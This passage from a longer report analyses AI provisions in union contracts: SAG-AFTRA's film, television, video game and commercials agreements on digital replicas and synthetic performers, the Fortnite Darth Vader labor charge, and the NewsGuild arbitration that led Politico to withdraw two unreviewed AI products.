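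The union can take violations of any of these rules to arbitration, but the 2023 contract limits the remedy to money. Unlike the arbitrator in the insurance example, the arbitrator here cannot order a studio to end a violation, for instance by removing an unauthorized replica from a finished film.

### The gaps that the 2026 contract closed

Negotiations for the next contract began in February 2026, paused in March so that the studios could bargain with the writers, and resumed on April 27. The parties announced a deal on May 2. The meetings at which union members proposed terms had produced "a very long list of proposals", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Many of the new AI terms address particular loopholes in the 2023 wording. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*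 (2026) describes these terms for agents. The union has since published the full memorandum, whose wording will matter in any dispute.

**Replicas without a scan.** The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation", which in practice meant a scan. But a studio can now build a replica from the footage it shot for the film. A replica of the bank guard made this way fitted neither 2023 definition. It was not employment-based because the guard had not taken part in making it, and the rules for independent replicas applied only to people without a job in that role. The 2026 contract classifies it as an employment-based replica, with the same rules on consent and pay. The agents' summary presents this as a clarification, which would let the union argue that the 2023 contract already covered such replicas.

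The 2023 contract let studios use replicas and alter performances without consent if the result stayed substantially as scripted, but it did not specify which script. Suppose an actor played a guard who tried to stop robbers, and after filming the producer rewrote the scene so that the guard helped them. The producer could have argued that the altered scene followed the new script. Since 2026, only a script that the performer received by the last day of performing the scene counts. Producers can still argue over what "substantially" means, and the agents' summary lists no change to the exemption for adjusting dialogue.

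Under the 2023 contract, a studio could digitally alter an actor's voice and lip movements to dub a film into a foreign language without the actor's consent. SAG-AFTRA told members that this exception to the consent rules carried over existing practice, since its contracts already permitted dubbing. In ordinary dubbing, however, another person supplies the voice, whereas a replica makes the original actor appear to speak fluent Korean, for example, in a performance the actor never gave and may dislike. The 2026 contract requires consent for such replicas, but only in productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. It therefore does not stop studios from using replicas to dub their existing libraries without the actors' consent.

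**Pay for independent replicas.** The 2023 contract left the price of an independent replica to bargaining, so a performer with little bargaining power could have ended up with a token fee. The minimum is now the day performer rate, plus residuals if a live performance would have earned them. This floor is modest because it appears to be one day's pay whether the replica has one line or the leading role. A performer whose likeness is worth more therefore still has to rely on the power to refuse.

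**Transfer.** The 2023 rules bound the producer, but the producer could sell a replica to a buyer who had never signed a union contract. Under the 2026 contract, the producer remains responsible for compliance after a sale unless the buyer promises in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's financial responsibility. The union has 21 days to respond and may not unreasonably withhold its approval.

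This clause can reach beyond the employer that signed it. If a studio sold its replicas to an AI developer, either the studio would have to answer for what the developer did with them or the developer would have to accept the union's rules. (A separate clause, matching the writers', requires notice when a studio licenses performances for AI training.)

The 2026 contract also made several smaller repairs:

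| Subject | 2023 rule | Problem | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Actors could consent at hiring, with no exception for strikes | A studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors | No use during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Security | No standard in the replica terms | Someone could steal or misuse a replica | Access only for people with a legitimate business need, and "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect the file |
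| Minors | No separate replica rule; the general section on nudity still applied | A replica could appear in a scene that no child could perform | No nudity or simulated sex |
| Reason for scanning | Notice and consent, but no reason | A studio could scan a whole cast in case the replicas proved useful | An "articulable business reason" |

Without the strike rule, better replicas would weaken the union's main source of bargaining power. But the rule does not stop a studio from using alterations that need no consent to finish a film during a strike.

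The rule on reasons for scanning is the weakest of the four, because a producer can easily give a business reason such as "We might need reshoots." Producers also don't have to disclose the reason automatically, so an actor may have to ask for it, or the union may have to file a grievance. The rule might still discourage a studio from scanning everyone by default, since the studio would need to have a reason ready.

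### Synthetics and the "Tilly Tax"

Consent rules cannot protect an actor from a synthetic performer, because there is nobody to ask for consent. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) explains that a figure made to resemble an actual performer falls under the replica rules instead. The 2023 contract made one exception to this division by requiring a performer's consent for a synthetic if the producer put the performer's name and facial feature into a prompt and the result had that performer's recognizable eyes, nose, mouth or ears. A producer who used an unlabeled photograph instead of a name could argue that the rule didn't apply.

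For other synthetics in human roles, the 2023 contract required only that a studio notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any" when it wanted to use one in place of a performer it would have hired under the contract. The contract did not limit when a studio could use such a synthetic, and "if any" allowed the studio to argue that it owed nothing.

Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, made synthetic performers a major issue in Hollywood in 2025. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected the union to demand a fee, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", that would require any production using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

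That explanation is not very convincing. A tax on something the studios never do would cost them nothing, so their refusal suggests that they wanted to keep the option open, or at least feared setting a price before they knew what synthetics would be worth. Advertisers had already accepted a price in the 2025 commercials contract. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a producer who uses a synthetic alongside at least one human principal on camera must pay 1.5 session fees, plus benefit contributions and, where applicable, use and holding fees.

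In film and television, the union and the studios instead agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances", and the studios agreed that human performers will continue to do the work the contract covers. The studios also stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. Producers must show that value compared with both a live performer and a digital replica. They must also follow a "strict notice and bargaining schedule", and the union may take violations to arbitration and seek damages greater than a human performer's pay for the role.

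"Do not intend" is weaker than "will not". A studio accused of a violation could argue that it had no such intention in May 2026 but has since changed its mind. However, the agents' summary lists this statement among the commitments the union can enforce in arbitration, and an arbitrator would probably be reluctant to treat it as meaningless.

### A synthetic neighbor in a sitcom

For example, suppose a studio produces a half-hour comedy and wants an AI-generated neighbor in four episodes. It could instead hire a guest actor under one of the contract's new half-hour deals, which has a minimum of $12,889 per episode before annual raises. The actor would cost at least $51,556 for the four episodes.

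The neighbor meets the definition of a synthetic because it looks like a real person, resembles nobody in particular, and has a generated voice. If the studio hired someone to supply the voice, the neighbor would no longer qualify, because the definition excludes any figure that a natural person voices. This may be the easiest way around the clause. The studio would have to pay a voice performer, but recording four episodes of dialogue could take much less time than filming them. The role must also be human, so the studio would owe the union nothing under this clause if the neighbor were a talking animal.

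The studio then notifies the union and has to explain what the synthetic adds. Suppose it gives three reasons:

1. **The synthetic is cheaper.** The union would reply that a lower cost adds value to the studio's accounts rather than to the program. The studio could answer that it will spend the savings on better sets, which viewers will see. The phrase "significant additional value" does not settle which of them is right.
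2. **The neighbor falls off a roof in the third episode.** This would have been a good reason if the only alternative were a live actor. But the studio could hire an actor and have the actor's digital replica fall off the roof, so the reason probably fails.
3. **Viewers are curious about AI actors.** This is the hardest reason for the union to answer, because a replica of an unknown actor would not attract the same curiosity. An arbitrator might find that publicity is not value to the production, or that it is.

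The comparison with replicas is the strongest part of the clause. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things. The main difference is that a replica is based on a performer who has consented and gets paid. If that is right, a studio can rarely justify a synthetic by what it makes possible on screen. Crabtree-Ireland said a producer might want one when the character is itself synthetic. A studio would have a better case for using one to play a hologram, for example.

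The two sides then bargain. They might agree on a payment to the union's benefit plans, or the studio might decide to hire an actor after all. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process, possibly including arbitration, to take about a month.

If the union and the studio don't agree and the studio uses the synthetic, the union can go to arbitration. A union normally has to prove that an employer broke the contract, but here the studio has to demonstrate the additional value. This helps the union, since the studio knows much more about why it wanted the synthetic. If the studio loses, damages would naturally start at $51,556. The union can ask for more, but the agents' summary gives no formula for how much. Arbitrators usually compensate losses rather than punish, so the union might have to show further losses, such as residuals and benefit contributions. The summary mentions damages but no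 power to halt production, so a studio willing to risk paying them could probably air the synthetic's performance anyway.

### Whether an undefined phrase can deter

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's sources. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports that critics within the union consider the phrase too vague to hold up and expect studios to test its limits. Crabtree-Ireland replies that companies are uncertain too, and that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent" because a studio that uses a synthetic risks losing in arbitration. The union also expects the month of delay to discourage producers, who have to book soundstages, locations and crew.

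The sitcom allows a rough comparison between this deterrent and the Tilly Tax, which would certainly have cost the studio $51,556. If the studio thinks it has an even chance of losing in arbitration, damages would have to be about $103,000 to have the same expected cost. At a one-in-four chance, they would have to be about $206,000, which is four times a performer's pay for the role, and nobody knows whether an arbitrator would award that much. Legal fees, delay and bad publicity would add to the deterrent, and a cautious studio might give the worst outcome extra weight.

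The union's argument is more persuasive for the next year or two than for the whole term of the contract. The first arbitration award will show studios roughly what counts as enough value. Arbitrators don't have to follow one another's rulings, but lawyers on both sides will read them, and if the union loses an early case, that will resolve much of the uncertainty in the studios' favor. The union therefore also has a reason to avoid arbitrating a borderline case. The delay will also matter less as studios learn to plan for it. A producer who decides to use a synthetic performer while the scripts are still being written can give notice then and lose no filming time.

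The deterrent is also likely to work better for one synthetic neighbor than for a whole synthetic cast. A production with twenty synthetics would save twenty salaries and much of the cost of filming, which might justify a long legal fight. But it would also be hard to reconcile with the principle favoring human performances, so the union would have a stronger case.

The tax also had weaknesses. It would have removed the savings on performers' pay, but a studio could still have saved on sets, travel and crew, and once it had paid the tax, the union would have had little basis for objecting. The 2026 clause at least requires a reason. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees the clause's vagueness as useful because the parties can work out the rules on real projects and write something more concrete in the next contract. That seems right, but a value test combined with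 a minimum payment would probably have protected performers better than either one alone.

### The vote and the first months

Members ratified the contract on June 4, 2026, with 91.42 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18 percent of eligible members therefore voted yes, and the low turnout makes it hard to tell how the membership as a whole regards the deal. As in the writers' deal, the AI terms were part of a larger package, which also included raises of 3 percent a year, higher streaming residuals and a merger of two pension plans that members had wanted for years.

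The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, a year longer than usual. The studios proposed the extra year for stability, and the union's magazine reports that the union agreed only after the employers made it worthwhile for members. RedShark News notes the drawback that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030. If synthetics become much cheaper or more popular before then, the union will have to rely on bargaining and arbitration under the 2026 wording.

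No studio appears to have been publicly reported using the synthetics clause by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the clause deters studios from using synthetics, because they told TheWrap in the spring that they weren't using them anyway, and any notices and negotiations could have stayed private. The union has continued to bargain over AI in neighboring fields. In October it reached a television animation deal with expanded AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*), and later that month members ratified that deal and a companion one for basic cable (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

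## Performers' contracts in video games and advertising

Some video games now generate speech while people play them, so a developer may not be able to listen to every line a digital replica speaks before release, as a film producer can. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract with the major game companies includes specific terms for this speech, which brings it closer than the Hollywood contracts to governing what a running AI system says. The union's 2025 contracts with advertisers cover only finished commercials, but they specify in more detail what a producer may do with a replica.

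### The video game agreement

SAG-AFTRA members went on strike against video game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI. The two sides reached a deal in June 2025, and members ratified it that July with 95.04 percent in favor, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). They were also voting on pay, including an immediate 15.17 percent raise. The contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, runs until October 31, 2028. TRT World lists Activision, Electronic Arts, Take 2 and WB Games among the companies it covers.

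The employers' last offer before the deal, dated May 9, 2025 and posted as SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), has detailed wording on AI. Accounts of the final contract match it on the main points, though some details may have changed in the last weeks of talks.

Suppose an actor voices an innkeeper in a fantasy game, and the developer wants to add dialogue using a replica of the innkeeper's voice. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's guide to the final text, describes a consent rule much like the one in film, which requires a separate signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The developer must also disclose whether the replica will generate speech live, and tell the actor about the game, including its genre and whether the part involves profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs.

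A developer may leave out these details about the game when it hires an actor in person. In a March 2025 comparison of the two sides' proposals, SAG-AFTRA (2025) explained that the details had to be compulsory for replicas because the actor would not be there when the developer created the performance. For example, an actor in a recording booth can refuse to read a slur, but will not be there to object if the developer has a replica read it.

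As in film, the developer must ask the actor again before using the innkeeper's voice in a different game, unless the actor agreed at the start to a described use in a planned franchise.

Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reports that, for prepared dialogue, the actor earns one session fee for every 300 lines the replica generates. A line averages ten words. Within 90 days of the game's release, the developer must report which characters used the replica and how it calculated the pay.

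These rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The union had wanted to identify performers from business records, such as their contracts, because game actors usually aren't recognizable in the characters they play. It also warned that a voice blended from several actors might fall outside the definition. The innkeeper would probably be covered, since the employers' offer extended the test to a performer "in the role of a character". But if the developer mixed the innkeeper's voice with a second actor's, the developer could argue that the result didn't replicate either actor.

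### Consent to speech that nobody has read

For a new quest, a writer types the lines, the actor's digital replica speaks them, and somebody listens to the result before the developer releases it. The actor could in principle read the whole script before consenting.

If players can ask the innkeeper anything, a language model writes a reply to each player's words and a voice model speaks it in the actor's voice a moment later. Nobody reads the reply first, and another player who asks the same question may get a different one. SAG-AFTRA told its members that it is "impossible to know in advance what will be spoken in your voice". Games have long assembled dialogue from recorded phrases, which the union compared to making a quilt from existing pieces, but with live generation the software also creates the phrases.

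The contract calls this "Real-Time Generation" and requires the actor's consent to the practice rather than to each line. The developer must tell the actor that the replica will speak live and must pay a higher minimum. The employers' offer did not require the developer to test the character, block any topics or show the actor sample conversations, though an actor with enough bargaining power could ask for such terms.

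The required disclosures don't work well for speech generated live. A developer planning a family-friendly innkeeper can truthfully say that the part requires no profanity or slurs, but a determined player may still get the innkeeper to say something vile. According to Slator, consent lapses if the use no longer matches the description, so the actor could argue that the developer had lost its permission. The developer could answer that it described the game accurately and the player caused the problem, and either argument could succeed. Even if the actor won, the developer might not have to switch the character off, because the offer, like the 2023 film contract, limited the remedy to money.

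The union had asked for more control. Under its March proposal, consent to live speech would have expired after five years unless the actor renewed it, with special provision for old games that could no longer be patched. The actor would have earned five times scale (the minimum session fee) for each year of use. The employers were offering a single payment of five times scale, which the union calculated as $500 a year over a game's ten-year run. GamesBeat reports that the final minimum is 7.5 times scale. The May offer had the same figure, with no annual payment or expiry date.

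This minimum does not rise with the amount of speech, while the pay for prepared lines does:

| Lines generated | Minimum for prepared lines (session fees) | Minimum for live speech (session fees) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2,100 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,334 | 7.5 |

Above 2,100 lines, the minimum payment is lower for live speech. The last row overstates what actors lose, because no actor could have recorded a million individual replies to players. Still, the contract gives developers a financial reason to use live speech, the kind actors can control least, for characters with many lines.

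The usage report is also less informative about live speech. An actor can compare a reported number of prepared lines with the dialogue in the game. For an innkeeper who speaks live, the developer reports the character and the payment soon after release, though players' conversations with the character may continue for years. The union wanted an annual count of live lines, partly to see how the technology was affecting human work, but the employers' last offer didn't include one.

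A strike suspends consent to the creation of new material with a replica. In the offer, this happened automatically for games that the union was striking, and performers could suspend their consent for other games by written notice. Live speech is again an exception, because the actor cannot revoke consent during a strike once a developer has built a live replica into a game, Slator reports. Developers have a practical reason for this, since players may already have paid for a game that depends on the character. But the innkeeper's replica could keep producing new dialogue for a company while the actor was picketing it.

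### The Darth Vader dispute

In May 2025, during the game strike, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could talk with players. An AI model generated his voice in imitation of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice actor, who had died in 2024. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic had to patch it.

Before his death, Jones agreed to this kind of use by signing a deal that let Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, use his archived recordings, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. SAG-AFTRA did not challenge his consent. In its statement, the union supported the right of performers and their estates to control replicas, but objected on behalf of the actors who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games.

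On May 19 the union filed an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The charge, as quoted in Newsday, accused Llama of changing terms of employment "without providing notice to the union or the opportunity to bargain" by replacing bargaining-unit work with AI-generated voices. Proskauer describes the dispute as being about the lack of notice and bargaining rather than the technology. The union relied on labor law because the new AI terms did not exist yet.

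No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. The contract members ratified that July covers Llama, which may have made the charge less urgent.

The new replica terms would probably not have prevented the dispute. They treat a replica made from recordings outside the game contract, such as Jones's film work, as "independently created". The employers' offer required consent and bargaining with the performer for such replicas, but waived both if a third party supplied the replica with the performer's authorization. A company in Respeecher's position could qualify as that third party. More fundamentally, Jones's consent did not help a soundalike actor who lost the job. Only the union could bargain for those actors, and the offer contained little about AI that replaces performers without copying them, beyond an acknowledgment that human performance is important.

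In April 2026 Epic made the technology more widely available through Conversations, which lets people who build their own areas of *Fortnite* add AI characters that respond to players, Carcasole reports. If a character's voice isn't identifiable as a particular actor's, the replica terms don't apply. Many of the people adding these characters presumably have no contract with the union either.

### Control and training in the Commercials Contracts

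Members approved the 2025 Commercials Contracts on May 21, 2025, by 96.90 percent to 3.10 percent (Von Till, Fritch and Crabtree-Ireland, 2025). The contracts run for three years, and one of them covers audio advertising. The union valued the whole package at $218.4 million in new earnings and benefit contributions.

As in film, a performer consents to a "reasonably specific description" of the replica's use. The film contract does not define that phrase, but the main commercials memorandum (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) illustrates it at length. In one example, an actor in a yogurt commercial consents to a replica whose character floats to represent the yogurt's lightness. The producer may then show the character flying or riding a magic carpet, because these also convey lightness, but needs new consent to show the character meditating on a mountaintop.

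The memorandum also restricts the content of the performance. Unless the description explicitly includes it, a producer may not use the replica to change the performer's physical traits, show the performer nude or partially nude, or create anything that "could be offensive to a reasonable person". The producer may change the color of a shirt but not the performer's accent. An arbitrator could apply these rules by watching the commercial. The rule on offensive material could be even more useful in a game with live speech, where an actor can't approve each line but could still limit all of them.

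Several other terms give performers control over replicas:

- If a producer first asks for consent on the day of the performance and the performer refuses in good faith, the producer may end the engagement but must pay for the day.
- A strike over the contract suspends consent to new performances.
- The performer can request a copy of any commercial that uses the replica.
- The producer must delete the replica when its right to run the commercial expires, unless the performer agrees in writing to let the producer keep it. The producer then has 90 days to certify the deletion in writing.

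The performer can rely on the certificate in a dispute but has no obvious way to check whether a vendor has kept a copy.

The producer pays 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which a replica replaces an in-person performance, and may credit one of those fees toward the payments for running the commercial. The performer also earns the same use and holding fees as for appearing in person.

The memorandum is much stricter about AI training than the 2026 film and television contracts, which require only notice of certain licenses. Advertisers need the union's consent to train generative AI on performances made under the contract, old or new, or to authorize anyone else to do so. Individual performers have no separate veto if the union agrees.

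An advertiser that transfers its rights in a commercial is no longer responsible for complying with the ban on training. The buyer must sign an agreement to follow the contract's relevant provisions, which presumably include the ban, but the union would have to enforce the ban against a company it may never have dealt with.

### Payment for synthetics in advertising

The advertisers' payment rule for synthetics, which TheWrap also calls a "Tilly Tax", dates from April 11, 2025, when the parties exchanged terms. They signed the memorandum on May 8. What an advertiser owes depends on how it uses the synthetic:

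| Use of a synthetic | What the advertiser owes |
|---|---|
| In a commercial with at least one human principal on camera | 1.5 session fees, benefit contributions on those fees, and any applicable use and holding fees |
| "Primarily or materially" to save money on performers | What a human performer would have earned in the role, including use and holding fees |
| In a commercial with only synthetics | A contribution, "if any", that the advertiser negotiates with the union |
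| After prompting an AI system with a performer's name, image or recording to create the synthetic | The performer's consent and at least the minimum session fee |

Except in the last case, the payments go to the union's benefit plans, since there is no performer to pay. An advertiser that replaces one of two actors with a synthetic performer therefore saves little or nothing on performers' pay.

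The second rule forbids using synthetics to save money, but the penalty is weak. An advertiser that breaks the rule owes what it would have paid a person, which could be less than the 1.5 session fees and other charges for a permitted use. An arbitrator might make the advertiser pay both amounts, but the memorandum doesn't clearly require that. The union would also have to prove why the advertiser chose a synthetic, although the word "materially" means saving money need not have been the main reason.

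The largest gap is commercials without any people. An advertiser that replaces one of two actors owes a fixed amount, but one that replaces both might negotiate the contribution down to nothing. The union could argue that an entirely synthetic cast is an obvious way to save money and demand the full human rate. It may well need that argument before the contract expires on March 31, 2028, because advertisers that can do without a film shoot have the most to save from AI.

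## Newsroom contracts and the Politico arbitration

While the performers' contracts mostly concern copies of people, journalists have bargained over what software may write, who has to check it, and whose name appears above it. They have also taken a dispute over an AI clause through arbitration, which neither the screenwriters nor the actors are publicly known to have done. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the news outlet Politico had broken its union contract by launching two AI products.

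Most newsroom clauses come from contracts of the NewsGuild, which represents 27,000 journalists across the US, according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025). In July 2026 the union's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios that between 85 and 90 of its contracts had explicit AI provisions (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). An earlier count, in the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, was "more than two dozen", so the number has roughly tripled. Both figures come from the union, and in both a promise to hold meetings about AI counts the same as a ban on AI layoffs.

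### Two duties in Politico's contract

Journalists at Politico and its sister outlet E&E News, which covers energy and the environment, formed a union called the PEN Guild in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024. The three-year contract took 20 months to negotiate, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two main duties that the contract's AI article gives Politico. First, Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Second, any use of AI in newsgathering must be "in compliance with POLITICO’s standards of journalistic ethics" and "involve human oversight", as quoted in Tani's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (2025).

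The duties of notice and oversight have different triggers. A program that helps one reporter search court records might require an editor's oversight but not notice, because it barely changes anyone's job. The reverse might be true of a program that assigns shifts.

The second duty takes most of its content from Politico's existing standards, which the union didn't negotiate. The negotiators made those standards enforceable against Politico, which saved them from writing a code of ethics for AI and gave an arbitrator something concrete to apply, including a stylebook. But Politico writes the standards and could presumably loosen them. It could not remove the requirement of human oversight in the same way, because that is in the contract itself.

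False reports can hurt journalists as well as mislead readers, which gives a union reason to bargain over accuracy. Amos Laor, the general counsel of the PEN Guild's parent union, argued that journalists' integrity affects their reputation, their relationship with readers and their ability to do their jobs. A source who has seen Politico publish nonsense, whether written by a person or by AI, may not return a Politico reporter's call.

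### Live Summaries and the Report-Builder

Politico first published AI-generated Live Summaries near the top of its homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate that October. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union alleged that Politico then quietly removed the errors without following its usual corrections procedure.

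The second product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025. Politico developed it with an outside company, CapitolAI, for subscribers to its expensive Pro service. When a subscriber asked about a policy issue, the tool wrote a report of about 500 words with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists.

Some of the reports were badly wrong. One discussed the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion-rights ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico had broken the news of that decision months before the Court announced it. A staff member also asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. The tool reported that the basket weavers were worried about data privacy and that the plumbers supported a tax deduction for tips. Journalists printed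 examples and taped them to an office wall.

The question about basket weavers was a trap, and no paying subscriber was likely to ask it. The error about *Roe* is more worrying because a subscriber could easily have asked about abortion law in good faith. Politico's product team corrected that error and some others after the newsroom pointed them out.

Workers told Reiber (2025), in *AI in Court*, that managers had defended the summaries as "just transcripts", which could not affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe speeches. Politico also argued that both tools came from the technology and business side of the company and fell outside the journalists' contract. It compared the Report-Builder to a search engine for its own articles and stressed that the tool was still in beta testing. Editors argued at the hearing that experimental AI tools were not subject to the newsroom's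 editorial standards, according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), which draws on a Nieman Lab report on the transcript.

The argument about who built the tools mattered most for other newsrooms because, if it had succeeded, a publisher could have avoided almost any newsroom AI clause by giving the project to another department. Politico was right that journalists cannot expect to control everything a publisher sells. A chatbot that answers questions about subscription bills, for example, does not concern them. But the Report-Builder drew on the journalists' articles, cited them and carried Politico's brand. The comparison with a search engine also fails, because a search engine returns articles that people have written and edited, whereas the Report-Builder composed new sentences, and that step caused the trouble.

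### The arbitrator's findings

The arbitrator ruled for the union on both duties and both products. Most coverage of the decision relies on the union's account, which Politico has not publicly disputed. In a note to staff that Ponsford reprints, Politico's chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and global editor-in-chief John Harris wrote that they respected the decision and would honor their commitments under the contract. They added that the media landscape was shifting and that Politico "must adapt quickly".

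The arbitrator found that Politico had given the union neither the required notice nor an opportunity to bargain over either product. The duty applies only to tools that materially affect jobs or could cause layoffs, so the arbitrator must have rejected the argument about transcripts. That seems right, because telling readers what happened at a convention is a large part of political reporters' work, even if they don't transcribe speeches.

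**Ethics and oversight.** Politico published Live Summaries without human editing and outside its usual system for publishing articles. They contained factual errors, lacked context and broke the stylebook, and Politico did not correct them. The Report-Builder's reports also had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors" that newsroom standards would not have allowed. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that the arbitrator called some of the tool's output "erroneous and even absurd".

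This second finding implies a broad reading of "newsgathering". Summarizing a live speech plausibly counts, but it is less obvious that a tool gathers news when it recombines articles Politico has already published. A different arbitrator might have allowed the Report-Builder for that reason.

In the ruling's most quoted passage, the arbitrator wrote that AI easily beats people if the goal is speed and an outlet will sacrifice accuracy and accountability for it. But when an outlet puts accuracy and accountability first, the arbitrator wrote, AI "as used in these instances" could not "yet" match the work of people. Those qualifications matter because models have improved a great deal since 2024, and the ruling does not forbid AI summaries. But Politico would still have been in violation with a better model, because the duties to give notice and provide human oversight don't depend on a tool's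 quality.

The arbitrator did not have to decide how much review is enough, because nobody at Politico reviewed anything. An editor who reads every summary before publication clearly provides oversight, but one who checks one in fifty, or only approves the prompt, may not. The question is especially awkward for a product like the Report-Builder, which wrote each report on demand for a single subscriber. Requiring a person to approve every output would remove most of the product's appeal, as it would for the video game characters that speak live.

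### From the first grievance to the remedy

The dispute took 21 months from the first grievance to the final agreement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Politico uses Live Summaries at the convention; the union files its first grievance |
| October 2024 | Politico uses Live Summaries at the vice-presidential debate |
| March 2025 | Politico launches the Report-Builder |
| July 11, 2025 | The arbitrator holds a hearing |
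| November 26, 2025 | The arbitrator rules for the union |
| May 2026 | Politico agrees to withdraw both products |

The NewsGuild's announcement of the final agreement, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, dates the start of the grievances over both products to August 2024, but the Report-Builder wasn't available to subscribers until seven months later. In June 2025, Tani reported that the union had filed a complaint "earlier this year". Most likely, the first grievance concerned only the convention summaries, and the union filed another over the Report-Builder in 2025. If so, Politico used Live Summaries again within weeks of the first grievance and launched a second unreviewed product while the first dispute was pending.

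After the ruling, the two sides negotiated a remedy for about six months. Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. The union called this the most powerful outcome possible and mentioned no payment in its announcement.

Giving 60 days' notice of the Report-Builder would have delayed Politico's launch by about two months, or somewhat longer if bargaining had dragged on. By giving no notice, Politico launched the tool at once and apparently kept it running for 14 months. But it then lost the product completely and attracted a lot of embarrassing publicity, whereas the union might have accepted a modified version in bargaining. Breaking the contract was probably a bad decision for Politico, but only because the union was willing to pursue the case for so long.

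Arbitration is slow in disputes that don't involve AI, too. *The Washington Post* fired the columnist Karen Attiah in September 2025 over social media posts, and an arbitrator ordered the paper to reinstate Attiah with back pay the following August (Fortune, 2026). Back pay makes up for much of what a fired worker loses during a year of waiting. There is no similar remedy for someone who read a false summary on Politico's homepage in 2024, or for a reporter whose sources read it. Delay therefore weakens a clause on what AI publishes more than one on pay or dismissal. Negotiators could require the employer to suspend a disputed tool until the arbitrator rules, or set a fast schedule like the one for synthetics in film.

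The PEN Guild could collect evidence easily because customers could see both products' errors. Its journalists only had to read the homepage or type a question. A newsroom union would find it much harder to prove a breach involving an internal tool that ranked story pitches or scored reporters' productivity, because it would need the company's records.

### What the award settles for other newsrooms

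The union called the ruling an important precedent for the whole US news industry. Legally, it binds only Politico and the PEN Guild, because arbitrators don't have to follow one another's decisions. Many contracts also lack one of the two duties. A union whose contract requires notice but doesn't mention ethics can get little help from the second half of the ruling.

At Politico, the arbitrator's reading of the contract's AI article will probably hold until the contract expires, which should be in 2027. Politico could then propose narrower wording, such as a definition of newsgathering that excludes products for subscribers.

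The award has more influence as an example. Wang (2025), writing for a labor-law blog, counts it among the first rulings on whether negotiated AI protections in journalism are enforceable. Publishers' lawyers now know that an arbitrator has rejected the arguments that a tool was experimental and that another department built it. They may advise clients to give notice even where the contract is ambiguous, since a 60-day wait is better than 21 months of litigation and a withdrawn product.

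### How other newsroom clauses differ

Newsroom unions have tried different approaches, and small differences in wording matter a lot. The table compares five contracts on four subjects. A dash means that published summaries of the contract mention no term on that subject.

| Contract | Jobs | Bylines and refusal | Disclosure | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Republic* | No AI layoffs, pay cuts or filling of vacancies | – | – | AI may be a complementary tool but not the primary one |
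| Ziff Davis | – | – | Label AI-generated content | – |
| ABC News | No layoffs of current staff due to generative AI | – | – | – |
| VTDigger | – | Writers may withhold bylines and raise ethical objections | – | – |
| Five McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho | AI may not replace staff or reduce pay or hours | No AI impersonation of journalists | – | AI may do union members' work only under their direct control |

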